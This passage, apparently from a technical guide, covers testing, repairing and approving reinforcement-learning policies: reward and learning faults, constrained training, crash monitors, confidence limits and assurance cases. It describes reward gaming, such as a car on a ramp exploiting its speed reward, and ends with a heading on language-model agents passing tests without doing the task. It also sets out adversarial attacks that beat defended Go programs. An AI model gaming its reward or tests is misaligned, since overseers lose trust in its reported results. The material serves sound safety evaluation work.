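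If engineers have no safe run to compare, they can ask a human pilot for one, plan a path by hand and check it in the simulator, or use another policy. For each crash that Kang and colleagues counted, their second policy passed the same test, so its run is a candidate. Engineers still need to check that run against every safety limit, because the test applied only the rule that defined a crash. If nobody can find a safe run, the ranking test is inconclusive, and the test case may be unsolvable.

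Several failures described earlier are easy to sort this way. The car on the ramp had a reward fault, because it raised the average speed that its reward measured. KataGo's failure with the ring of stones is a learning fault, since losing a game never scores higher than winning it. Polvara and colleagues' landing drone also had a learning fault, because landing earned more than drifting sideways.

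### Dividing learning faults

A learning fault can come from missing training conditions, weak optimisation, or wrong or interacting features. Engineers can start with the training records, which take the least effort to check and show how often the policy met the condition in which it failed. If the policy met it often, they can continue training on the same conditions or train again from a different random start. If the failure then disappears, that suggests weak optimisation. If it persists, they have a reason to probe and ablate features, which is slower.

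If the condition was rare or absent in training, engineers can add it. As with the delivery drone, they also need to train a second copy of the policy for just as long without the new condition, to separate the condition's effect from that of longer training.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Reward fault | The failing behaviour earns at least as much as the best known safe run | Change the reward or add a constraint |
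| Missing training conditions | The condition is rare in the training records, and practising it helps more than equal extra training | Widen the training conditions |
| Weak optimisation | More training on the same conditions removes the failure | Train longer, or change the algorithm or the network |
| Wrong or interacting features | The failure persists in familiar conditions, and editing the features changes it | Add cases that separate the confused cues |
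| Task too hard for the machine | No controller passes | Restrict where the policy may operate, or change the hardware |

These causes can occur together, so a successful repair is only moderate evidence about the cause.

The wrong remedy can make a failure more common. Engineers often have a policy practise on its recorded failures. This can work for a learning fault, because the reward discourages the recorded behaviour. But the close pass earns 60 points and the safe flight earns 54, so the same practice could teach the drone to fly too close more often.

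### Constrained training

Engineers can avoid guessing the size of a penalty by writing the safety requirement as a constraint. They define a cost, such as 1 for every step within 0.25 metres of a tree, and a limit on the average total cost per flight. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) uses the term "feasible set" for the policies that stay within every limit. Training should then find the policy in that set with the highest return.

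The usual method introduces a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on each unit of cost. If J_r is a policy's average return and J_c its average cost, training looks for

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0 of J_r − λ × (J_c − d).

As *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains, an ordinary algorithm can do this by training on the reward r − λ·c, where r is the original reward and c the cost at each step. A second calculation adjusts the price:

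new λ = max(0, λ + η × (J_c − d))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. PPO-Lagrangian combines this multiplier with PPO, the algorithm that trained the delivery drone. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on motion planning for automated driving, lists PPO-Lagrangian as a standard version of the method.

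In the invented example, d is 0.3 close steps per flight and η is 0.5. We ignore discounting and assume that the drone always relearns the best route before the next adjustment. The penalty per close step starts at 0, so the drone flies the close route and takes 3 close steps per flight. The penalty rises to 1.35 and then to 2.7. The safe route scores higher when the penalty is above 2, so the drone switches to it. The drone now takes no close steps, so the penalty falls by 0.15 at each adjustment. After five adjustments the penalty is 1.95, and the drone goes back to the close route.

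*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) traces this oscillation to the multiplier, which responds late because it adds up past violations. The paper's method damps the oscillation with a PID controller, a standard tool from control engineering that also reacts to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing.

A limit on the average can also permit behaviour that stakeholders would reject. With d at 0.3, the drone may make a close pass with three close steps on one flight in ten. That policy earns 54.6 points on average, more than the 54 from always flying safely, so it is the best policy under this constraint. If no close pass is acceptable, the limit has to be 0, or the constraint has to apply at every step.

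A single multiplier handles constraints that must hold at every step badly. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that using the same multiplier in all states usually makes a policy too cautious where there is little danger, yet still unsafe in hazardous states. For the drone, a multiplier high enough to keep it away from trees in a narrow gap might also make it fly needlessly wide in an open field.

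The multiplier method is guaranteed to converge to the best policy only with unlimited data, so engineers still have to test the result. They also have to think of what to limit. The method does give them a requirement that stakeholders can discuss, because most people can judge a limit on close passes more easily than a weight of 3.2.

### Reading the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) offers a remedy for hazards that the designer forgot. It treats the written reward as evidence about the true objective and interprets it in light of the environment the designer wrote it for. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), explains that the designer in this account knows the true reward only implicitly.

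The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β measures how well the designer writes rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. If two possible true rewards would lead to the same behaviour in training, the written reward gives no evidence about which is correct.

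Suppose someone writes the drone's reward for an open field. The true reward might have no penalty for flying close to a tree, or it might subtract 10 points for each close step. No flight in the field comes near a tree, so the written reward fits both possibilities equally well. Later the drone meets a tree. A route with three close steps is worth 60 points if there is no penalty and 30 if there is, while the safe route is worth 54 either way.

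If closeness has a 10 per cent chance of mattering, the close route is worth 57 on average, so a drone that maximised its average reward would still take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the drone plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible rewards. The worst case is 30 for the close route and 54 for the safe one, so the drone keeps clear of the tree even though nobody wrote a penalty for closeness.

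Inverse Reward Design tested its method in a small grid world called Lavaland. The designer wrote a reward for reaching a target, with a preference for dirt over grass, and the training maps contained only those types of ground. The test maps were 5 per cent lava. A robot that planned directly from the written reward often drove through the lava, and one that used inverse reward design did so much less often. The method also worked when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements for each square. It did worse when the written reward relied on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it then had to reproduce behaviour planned from those labels using weights on the raw measurements, and the labels are not a weighted sum of the measurements.

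Worst-case planning makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, including things the designer would have liked, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect robots will need to ask the designer questions instead. Their method must also solve a planning problem many times, and it considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. If none of those sums is close to the true reward, the method cannot recover it.

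When engineers borrow a reward, the method's result depends on which environment they name as the original. Jiang and Song wrote their landing reward for a simulator without obstacles, so it is not evidence that passing close to obstacles is acceptable. If engineers instead told the method that someone had designed the reward for a simulator with trees, close passes there would count as evidence that the designer did not mind them.

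### Retraining on recorded crashes

Kang and colleagues tested how well recorded crashes can repair a policy. They used BipedalWalker, the simulated two-legged robot, because the valley car was too simple and CARLA would have needed more than a month of training. The repair had four steps:

1. Run one of the six search methods for 12 hours and collect the crashes.
2. Split the crashes into single steps, and mix 10,000 of these with 90,000 steps from the robot's ordinary training data.
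3. Retrain the policy on this mixture, drawing each crash step ten times as often as an ordinary one. Crash steps then make up just over half of what the policy practises.
4. Run every search method for another 12 hours on the repaired policy and count the crashes.

The table shows how the number of crashes changed. Each row is a separate repair, and a minus sign means fewer crashes than before.

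| Crashes used for the repair | Random | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | G-Model | SeqDivFuzz | QDFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −8.1% | −24.5% | −0.2% | −7.9% | +15.3% | −51.2% |
| MDPFuzz | −10.7% | −19.5% | −0.7% | −9.1% | +23.5% | −59.3% |
| CureFuzz | +47.8% | +26.1% | 0.0% | −13.1% | +17.6% | −57.7% |
| G-Model | +27.6% | +15.3% | −2.4% | −14.1% | +17.6% | +2.9% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5% | −6.7% | −2.0% | −11.9% | −11.8% | −79.5% |
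| QDFuzz | +15.1% | +30.7% | −1.5% | −19.5% | +22.4% | −41.5% |

After the repair, QDFuzz found 41.5 per cent fewer crashes but MDPFuzz found 30.7 per cent more, so a team that used only QDFuzz would have missed the increase. The repair that used CureFuzz's crashes was worse still, since random testing then found 47.8 per cent more crashes than before. Kang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and advise engineers to filter out extreme or unusual crashes before retraining.

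They also credit QDFuzz's 41.5 per cent to the variety of its crashes. The last column of the table weakens that explanation, because four of the other five repairs reduced QDFuzz's count by more than the repair using its own crashes did. QDFuzz's crashes may simply be easy to remove in this robot.

Only the repair that used SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced the number of crashes found by every method. The study's table shows reductions of 2.0 to 79.5 per cent, although its text gives the lower figure as 17.5 per cent. Before the repair, SeqDivFuzz had found only 85 crashes, compared with 8,952 for MDPFuzz. Kang and colleagues suggest that SeqDivFuzz leaves a more useful set of crashes because it discards near-copies.

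Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. Every figure in SeqDivFuzz's column is based on fewer than 110 crashes, and in the earlier comparison MDPFuzz's count varied by about 9 per cent between repetitions. The figures in CureFuzz's column hardly change. In the earlier comparison, CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes from 1,000 starting seeds in every repetition, so it may reach a ceiling that hides any improvement. The experiment also covers only one robot and one trained policy.

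Kang and colleagues also reran 1,000 random tests that they had kept separate. The original policy failed 1.6 per cent of them. Between 0.9 and 2.0 per cent were regression faults, meaning tests that the original policy passed and the repaired one failed. These rates are about as high as the original failure rate.

Two policies can have the same failure rate but fail in mostly different situations. The failure rate was 1.6 per cent both before and after the SeqDivFuzz repair, but 1.4 per cent of the tests were regressions. This means that about 14 of the 16 failures after the repair were new, and the repair must have fixed about 14 old ones.

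### Restricting use with a monitor

When retraining does not work, or no controller could do better, engineers can limit the conditions in which the policy operates. A wind limit is easy to enforce if the drone or its operator can measure the wind before take-off. Other limits need a monitor that detects problems during the flight and switches control to a simpler system.

Kang and colleagues trained one such monitor on the recorded crashes from each of six search methods. Each monitor takes 25 consecutive steps of observations and actions and predicts whether the run will end in a crash. They tested each one on the crashes from all six methods. Accuracy ranged from 93.17 to 100 per cent and was usually above 95. The monitors usually flagged less than 1 per cent of safe runs by mistake, and never more than 5.16 per cent.

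The accuracy figures overstate how well the monitors would work in use. Crashes made up 30 per cent of the samples, so a monitor that always predicted safety would be 70 per cent accurate. The monitor trained on random testing's crashes scored 93.17 per cent on CureFuzz's crashes, with a false alarm rate of 0.24 per cent. If crashes also made up 30 per cent of the test set, the monitor missed about 22 per cent of them, and those misses were nearly all of its errors.

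False alarms also add up when a monitor runs continuously. A 300-step run contains 12 separate stretches of 25 steps. With a false alarm rate of 0.24 per cent per stretch, the monitor would raise about 3 false alarms in 100 safe runs. This robot crashes in fewer than 2 runs in 100, so most alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if the fallback is a gentle landing, but less so if it is a car braking hard on a motorway.

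For crashes, the monitors received the last 25 steps before the robot fell. The experiment therefore shows that a crash can be recognised just before it happens, but not that a fallback controller would have time to prevent it.

### Three defences for Go programs

Go is a harder test of widening the training conditions, because researchers have kept attacking the repaired programs. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues examined three defences against the cyclic attack, in which KataGo evaluates a ring-shaped group of its stones as safe when it is in danger.

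KataGo's developers tried the simplest defence, which was to train the program on positions containing such rings. From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of the games that KataGo played against itself in training began from hand-written positions of this kind, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. The retrained program no longer lost to the original attacker, but when researchers continued training the attacker against it, the attacker began to win again.

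The second defence had nine rounds. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, using that attacker in 18 per cent of the practice games, and then trained the attacker against the new version of KataGo. KataGo soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against each attacker it had practised with. For the third defence, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer.

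The table shows attacks developed against the defended programs. A program that examines more positions before each move plays better, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 positions per move.

| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" of two stones, with no ring | 512 | 91% |
| Same | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
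| Hand-written positions plus examples of both attacks above, May 2024 version | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Long ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Same | Same long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The attacker with the long ring won only 4 per cent of games when the defended program examined 4,096 positions per move. The original attacker had won 97 per cent against the undefended KataGo at that setting. Another attack, described in *Iterated adversarial training*, won 91.5 per cent of games against the same defended program at 512 positions per move and 5 per cent at 4,096.

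However, none of the defences removed the weakness. The long-ring attacker needed less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defended program. The project summary, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes defending against any fixed attack as quick and easy, so a program's record against old attacks tells us little about how well it will do against new ones.

A KataGo developer gives a plausible reason in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about these results. Rings can differ in size, the space they enclose, the state of the group inside and many other respects, which combine into an enormous number of situations. Ordinary training games contain too few rings to cover these situations. What the network learns about one kind of ring does not transfer well to others, so an attacker needs only one kind that still works.

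The developer explains the gift attack differently. The attack depends on a rule against repeating an earlier board position, which almost never affects the best move. When the developer changed the rule, the network's predictions for these positions stayed the same, so the network had apparently learned to ignore the rule. This fault lasts only two or three moves, so it is easier to correct by looking further ahead.

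These results probably overstate the danger for a drone, because wind does not adapt to the policy. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past it, which suggests that training on more varied conditions can work well when a single factor was missing. The problem is harder to fix when the missing condition has many variants and engineers train on only a few.

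### Retesting a repaired policy

The robot and Go results support the following order of work after a repair:

1. **Set failures aside before retraining.** Group the known failures by behaviour and keep some from each group out of the retraining data. If the repaired policy passes the failures it practised but not the others, it has learned particular cases and not a general correction.
2. **Rerun the old failures.** Record the safety margin as well as the result, to distinguish a smaller violation from a full repair.
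3. **Rerun the tests that the old policy passed.** Count regression faults separately from repairs, because they can cancel out in the overall failure rate.
4. **Search again with a method that played no part in the repair.** Run it on both the old and the new policy for the same time, and compare the number and kinds of failures. The search for situations in which only the new version fails, which Lee and colleagues used to compare ACAS X with TCAS, fits here too.
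5. **Repeat the ranking test on every new kind of failure.** If the engineers changed the reward, they should use the new one.

After engineers change the reward function, they cannot compare the old and new policies by their returns. The drone may get a lower return than before because it now loses points for flying close to trees. They have to compare the two versions by outcomes they measure separately, such as arrivals and distance to the nearest tree.

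Each round of repair also fits the policy more closely to the tests that guided it, so the final search should use previously unused test cases.

The new search needs enough computing to find failures that a weaker search would miss. The long-ring attacker needed about 500 days of computing on a single graphics processor before it won 60 per cent of its games against the defended KataGo, which searched 256 positions per move. A team that stopped after a week might have found no working attack and concluded that the repair had succeeded.

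## Judging how much the tests have shown

After the last round of repair, someone has to approve the policy, restrict its use or reject it. The decision depends on how often the policy might fail in use, and even a policy that passes every test can have a high failure rate.

### When no run fails

Suppose a drone makes n test flights without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the flights are independent, the probability of this record is (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. Testers usually look for the rate at which the record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

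(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This p is the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate. A tester who always follows this rule will set the limit too low at most 5 per cent of the time. For large n the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

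For a delivery service that makes 100 flights a day, 20 test flights without a failure are compatible with almost 14 failures a day. Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean one failure every ten days on average. If one failure occurs during the tests, testers need 93 runs instead of 59 to show a rate below 5 per cent.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives a lower limit of 83.2 per cent on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials, which allows a failure rate of up to 16.8 per cent. This is higher than the one-sided limit of 13.9 per cent because the survey uses a two-sided interval, with a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end. Someone who only needs to know how bad the policy could be can use the one-sided limit.

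### Intervals for the drone results

When some runs fail, testers can use the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate an exact interval, from the lowest to the highest success rate reasonably compatible with the results. These are the two-sided 95 per cent intervals for the delivery drone, which flew 20 times in each condition.

| Condition | Successes | Interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tree, still air or 2.25 m/s wind | 20 of 20 in each | 83% to 100% |
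| One tree, 4.5 m/s | 19 of 20 | 75% to 99.9% |
| One tree, 9 m/s | 11 of 20 | 32% to 77% |
| One tree, 18 m/s | 8 of 20 | 19% to 64% |
| Three trees, still air | 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% |

The drone might fail one flight in four at 4.5 m/s, the highest wind in which Senczyszyn and colleagues consider it safe. The intervals for the two strongest winds overlap too much to tell which is worse.

Comparing two versions of a policy takes more runs than many engineers expect. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy, at the usual 5 per cent significance level and with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

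### A rule for acceptance

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) turns these limits into an acceptance test for organisations that buy a policy and cannot inspect its network or its reward. The buyer sets a maximum acceptable failure rate in advance, and accepts the policy only if the upper limit from the tests does not exceed that rate.

A run fails if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit. If only safety violations counted as failures, a policy could pass by ending every run early. The combined failure count works for deciding whether to accept or reject a policy, but engineers need separate records of missed goals and safety violations to diagnose a failure.

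The drone missed its target in one of 20 flights at 4.5 m/s, so the one-sided upper limit on its failure rate is 21.6 per cent, which is too high for any reasonable standard. This calculation favours the drone because it counts only missed targets as failures. Senczyszyn and colleagues do not report how many flights broke the separation limit, so nobody can calculate the combined failure rate.

GS and colleagues repeat the test over a grid of noise levels in the sensors and actuators. The levels at which the policy passes form its operational design domain, the conditions in which the buyer may use it. Each cell adds a chance of error, though. With 20 cells and 95 per cent confidence in each, the probability that all the limits are correct could be as low as 36 per cent (0.95 to the power of 20). If testers want 95 per cent confidence in the whole map, they can divide the 5 per cent chance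 of error among the cells. Each cell then needs 117 runs without a failure to show a failure rate below 5 per cent, about twice as many as for 95 per cent confidence in each cell alone.

### What counts as a separate run

These formulas assume that runs are independent and that testers draw them from the conditions the policy will meet in use. This is fairly easy to arrange in a simulator. GS and colleagues start every run from a newly drawn state with new random noise. But real trials often share an operator, a room or a battery, so several failures may have a single cause.

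*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, points out that the evidence for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects were tested, regardless of how many times the robot handled each one. By the same reasoning, 3,000 clean flights past one tree reveal little about flying through forests, even though they are strong evidence about that tree.

Testers must also fix the number of runs in advance. If they check the limit after every flight and stop as soon as it looks good enough, they will stop too often after a lucky streak. For tests that may end early, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remains valid whenever the testers stop.

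Recording a graded score can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. The same survey cites a comparison of two policies that needed 80 trials when testers recorded only success or failure, but 18 when they used a continuous score. This is another reason to record the drone's distance from the tree instead of only whether it kept to the limit. However, fewer trials will also include fewer rare events.

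### Estimating rare failures

Showing that failures are rarer than 1 in a million takes about 3 million clean random runs. Importance sampling can reduce the work by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then correcting for the extra attention. If p(x) is the probability of condition x in use and q(x) is its probability in the tests, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × sum of [fail(x) × p(x)/q(x)] over the n runs,

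where fail(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This is the weighting that the sepsis researchers used on patient records, but here the testers choose the sampling probabilities themselves.

Suppose a violent gust occurs on 1 flight in 1,000 and makes the drone crash one time in five. The true crash rate is then 2 in 10,000. Testers simulate 1,000 flights and include a gust in half of them, so they see about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002, which matches the true rate. Its standard error is about a tenth of the estimate. Ordinary random testing would need about 500,000 flights for the same precision.

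Now suppose that low sun dazzles the scanner on 1 flight in 500, and that half of those flights crash. This adds 10 crashes in 10,000 flights to the 2 that gusts cause. If the testers never simulate low sun, their estimate stays at 2 in 10,000 when the true rate is 12 in 10,000. The standard error does not include this error, because it measures only the variation among the conditions they sampled.

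Including the missing condition in the tests helps little if it is sampled very rarely. If low sun appears in 1 simulated flight in 10,000, each resulting crash has a weight of 20. About 95 per cent of 1,000-flight tests will contain no such crash and give an estimate near 2 in 10,000. Most of the others will contain one and give an estimate about 17 times too high. The method is correct on average, but almost every individual test is badly wrong. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and describes it in tests for rare harmful outputs of language models.

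One safeguard is to draw part of the test set from ordinary conditions. If a fifth of the runs are drawn this way, no weight can exceed 5. This limit prevents the most extreme estimates, but the testers may still miss cases with a low sun.

### How much importance sampling can save

Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found that random testing could miss failures entirely, sometimes even when it used as much computing as training had. They therefore used earlier, weaker versions of the policy, which failed more often, to learn which starting conditions were dangerous, and then sampled those conditions more heavily.

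In simulated driving and humanoid control, this method needed far fewer runs than random testing to estimate the failure rate. Random testing is slow because it produces so few failures. If a policy fails once in 100,000 runs, a random test of 500,000 runs will produce five failures on average, which is enough for only a rough estimate.

The saving depends on the final policy failing in roughly the same places as earlier versions. Retraining can introduce regression faults, which are failures the earlier versions did not have. A sampler that learned from those versions would rarely select the situations where the new failures occur, so the estimated failure rate could fall even though the policy had become more dangerous.

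More recent methods try to cover several failure regions at once. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) uses a mixture of sampling distributions and adjusts them in stages as it finds failures. In its numerical examples, it accurately estimated failure probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds a bound on the estimate's error after a limited number of samples. Both are useful when engineers can assign probabilities to the operating conditions. An approver should still ask which conditions the testers left out.

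### Why a search does not give a failure rate

Fuzzers and stress tests choose each case because it looks likely to fail, so the proportion of failures depends on how good the search is. For example, Lee and colleagues' search for near-collisions between aircraft produced them far more often than ordinary simulation did. Importance sampling can correct for this bias only if testers know the probability of choosing each case. Most fuzzers alter earlier cases based on their results, which makes this probability very hard to calculate.

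The formula for clean runs does not apply to a directed search either. A thousand fuzzing attempts without a failure do not establish a failure rate below 3 in 1,000, because the fuzzer may have tested only a small region where the policy does not fail.

A search can find failures that random testing missed. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) did this with two search methods on a commercial self-driving truck system. One valid failure refutes a claim that the system never fails, but to learn how much that failure matters, engineers have to estimate how often the conditions that cause it occur.

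### Tests that engineers have used before

A policy that passes the tests used to retrain it may have learned only those cases. Even without retraining, choosing whichever of several versions scores best on the tests makes that version look better than it is.

Suppose engineers train 20 versions of a policy, each with a true failure rate of 5 per cent. They test each version 59 times and treat a run with no failures as evidence that its true rate is lower than that. Each version has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 63 per cent. If the engineers report only that version, their result will look rigorous even though the version is no better than the others.

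The remedy is a sealed test set that nobody uses until the engineers have chosen one version and stopped changing it. An independent team should draw the cases from the intended operating conditions and keep them hidden from the engineers. In the example, the chosen version would then have only a 5 per cent chance of passing again by luck. If it fails and the engineers retrain on those failures, they need a new sealed set. They should also report how many final tests they have run, since a weak policy will eventually pass one.

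*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses a similar procedure to decide how little information robots in a team need to share. The researchers run the candidate policies and a reference policy on the same fresh scenarios. They accept a candidate only if its success rate is at most five percentage points below the reference policy's, after correcting for the number of policies compared. An engineer could test a repaired drone in the same way, with the old version as the reference. Safety violations would need a stricter margin than five points.

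### From the simulator to the real machine

A million simulated flights give a precise failure rate for the simulated drone. The real drone may face turbulence that the wind model leaves out, or its motors may respond more slowly than the simulated ones. Senczyszyn and colleagues assume that their simulator is faithful but warn that real flights may reveal loss scenarios it cannot reproduce.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for such differences with paired trials. They choose a random sample of test situations, run each one both in reality and in the simulator, and add the average difference to the result of a much larger set of simulations:

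estimated real success = (average real result − average simulated result, over the pairs) + average result of the further simulations.

If a drone succeeds in 40 of 50 real trials and in 45 of the matching simulated ones, the simulator overestimates the success rate by 10 percentage points. If the drone also succeeds in 92 per cent of 10,000 further simulated trials, the corrected estimate is 82 per cent. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs, and more simulations won't reduce that part.

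Badithela and colleagues evaluated robot-arm policies and reached similar precision with 20 to 25 per cent fewer hardware trials. They also describe a case where the simulator predicted reality so poorly that the method had no advantage over real trials alone.

The saving is modest, and the method cannot confirm very low failure rates on its own. If the simulator and reality agree in all 50 pairs, they could still disagree in up to 5.8 per cent of situations, by the formula for clean runs. The real failure rate could therefore be several per cent even if the simulated rate is 1 in 1,000. Engineers can use the real trials to look for specific errors in the simulator, such as a wrong motor delay, but they need many more trials or an independent safeguard to support a rate of 1 in 1,000.

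### What formal verification adds

Testers sample individual situations, whereas a formal verifier can prove that a property holds for every input in a region. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. The region contains every set of scanner readings that differs from the expected ones by no more than the sensor noise, and the property is that the robot never chooses to move forward.

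Some verifiers search the region for a counterexample. Others calculate a range for each of the network's outputs. Suppose these outputs are scores for actions, and the robot chooses the action with the highest score. If "forward" always scores between 1 and 3 and "left" between 4 and 6, the robot can't choose forward anywhere in the region. If the calculated range for forward is 1 to 5, the two ranges overlap and don't show whether the robot could choose forward. The verifier then divides the region into smaller parts, where it can calculate tighter ranges.

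The number of parts and the search time can both grow exponentially as the network gets larger. Finding all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action would show engineers where to retrain or restrict the policy, but this is harder still. On a small aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds (about an hour and three quarters). A probabilistic method took 0.3 seconds but covered only 90.5 per cent of the unsafe region, with an error of 0.06 per cent. All the survey's benchmarks, which also include balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft, use simple, fully connected networks.

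These proofs also cover only single decisions. A robot that never moves forward into an obstacle may still drift into it over several steps. To rule that out, engineers must verify the policy together with a model of how the robot moves, and small uncertainties accumulate with each step. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for this kind of verification. Policies with memory or based on transformers are even harder to verify. Even a successful proof applies to the real robot only if the model of its movement is accurate.

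Verification is most useful for a small network and a short list of critical properties, such as never ordering a climb towards another aircraft. It doesn't help with a hazard that nobody listed. Even if the engineers prove that the drone never flies straight at a tree, it may still pass 10 centimetres from the trunk. To rule that out, they would have to write the 0.25-metre limit as a property and prove it too.

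### Organising the evidence

The person approving a system may receive interval estimates, search results and proofs that each concern a different claim. Safety engineers connect them in an assurance argument, which divides a general claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, sketched one for systems that keep learning while in use. Their main claim, that the system is acceptably safe, rested on claims that it operates safely now, changes its behaviour safely, and can otherwise reach a safe fallback state. They left the evidence for these claims to later work.

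*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) provides a more practical procedure, AMLAS-RL, which has six stages and adapts an existing method for other kinds of machine learning. The paper's example is a simulated wheeled vehicle that delivers goods past one obstacle and eight zones that could damage its load.

| Stage | What the team does for the vehicle |
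|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Sets the safety requirements from the mission and a hazard study |
| 2. Requirements | Checks that the requirements make sense for the learned controller |
| 3. Data and test plans | Writes a training plan, an internal test plan and a separate verification plan |
| 4. Training | Designs the reward, trains the policy and runs 1,000 internal trials |
| 5. Verification | Gives the policy to an independent team for general and targeted tests |
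| 6. Deployment | Tests the whole system and records the sequence of events before each failure |

The developers can't see the verification plan, which protects it from the kind of reuse described above. If the policy fails at any stage, the team returns to an earlier stage.

The vehicle has to reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10 per cent of missions. These were the results:

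| Test | Reached the goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' 1,000 trials | 60.2% | 15.9 steps | 7.6% |
| Verifiers' 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
| Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues, who are independent of the developers, accept the general results but conclude from the targeted trials that the vehicle fails the first two requirements near an obstacle. This weakness did not show up in the developers' average. They send the vehicle back to stage 3.

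The evidence for the general results is weaker than it appears. The vehicle succeeded in 60.2 per cent of 1,000 trials, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 57 to 63 per cent. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59 per cent would have about a one in four chance of passing. A vehicle would need about 626 successes to show with 95 per cent confidence that its true rate is at least 60 per cent. The limit on unsafe zones applies to each mission, so an average of 16 steps in them does not show that the vehicle met it, because half the missions could include 32 such steps and the other half none.

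The verifiers also used a model checker to calculate a success rate of 60.4 per cent, after running 5,000 trials to estimate how the vehicle moves between simplified states. The calculation is formal, but it depends on sampled probabilities and on a state description that omits the vehicle's speed and direction, so it does not prove anything about the network itself.

Two formulas in the published example contain errors of a kind that an approver should look for in any assurance case. The reward subtracts a penalty of −10 for a collision, so a collision adds 10 points. The properties for the model checker swap the codes for arrival and collision, so the printed versions require the vehicle to crash in at least 60 per cent of missions. The results suggest that the team ran correct versions, but a verifier given the printed properties would have checked the wrong requirement.

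### Accepting, restricting or rejecting a policy

Accept the policy for its intended use only if:

- every listed hazard has a measurable limit that does not depend on the training reward;
- the stakeholders set an acceptable failure rate before the final test, and the upper confidence limit is below it;
- the final test used independent, unseen cases from the intended conditions, and the team reported every version it tried;
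- directed searches found no failure that would be unacceptable at its likely frequency;
- enough real trials support the simulator, or a tested safeguard covers the difference.

Restricting the policy is appropriate if it meets these conditions in only part of its intended range and the operator can detect the boundary in time. For example, a drone's wind limit is suitable only if someone can measure the wind and the drone can land safely when the wind rises. The restricted range needs its own final test.

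Rejecting a policy is warranted if an unacceptable failure remains under every practical restriction, or if the evidence is too weak to set a useful limit. Based on its published results, the delivery drone meets this standard for rejection even with a wind limit of 4.5 m/s, because it broke its separation limit in still air and might fail a quarter of its flights at the proposed maximum wind speed.

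## Reward faults in language-model agents

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, to complete tasks. The model is the policy. Its observation is the text so far, including the task and any tool output, and its action is the next piece of text or the next command. The reward usually comes at the end of the task, from a program that checks the result or another model that grades it.

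### Passing the tests without doing the task

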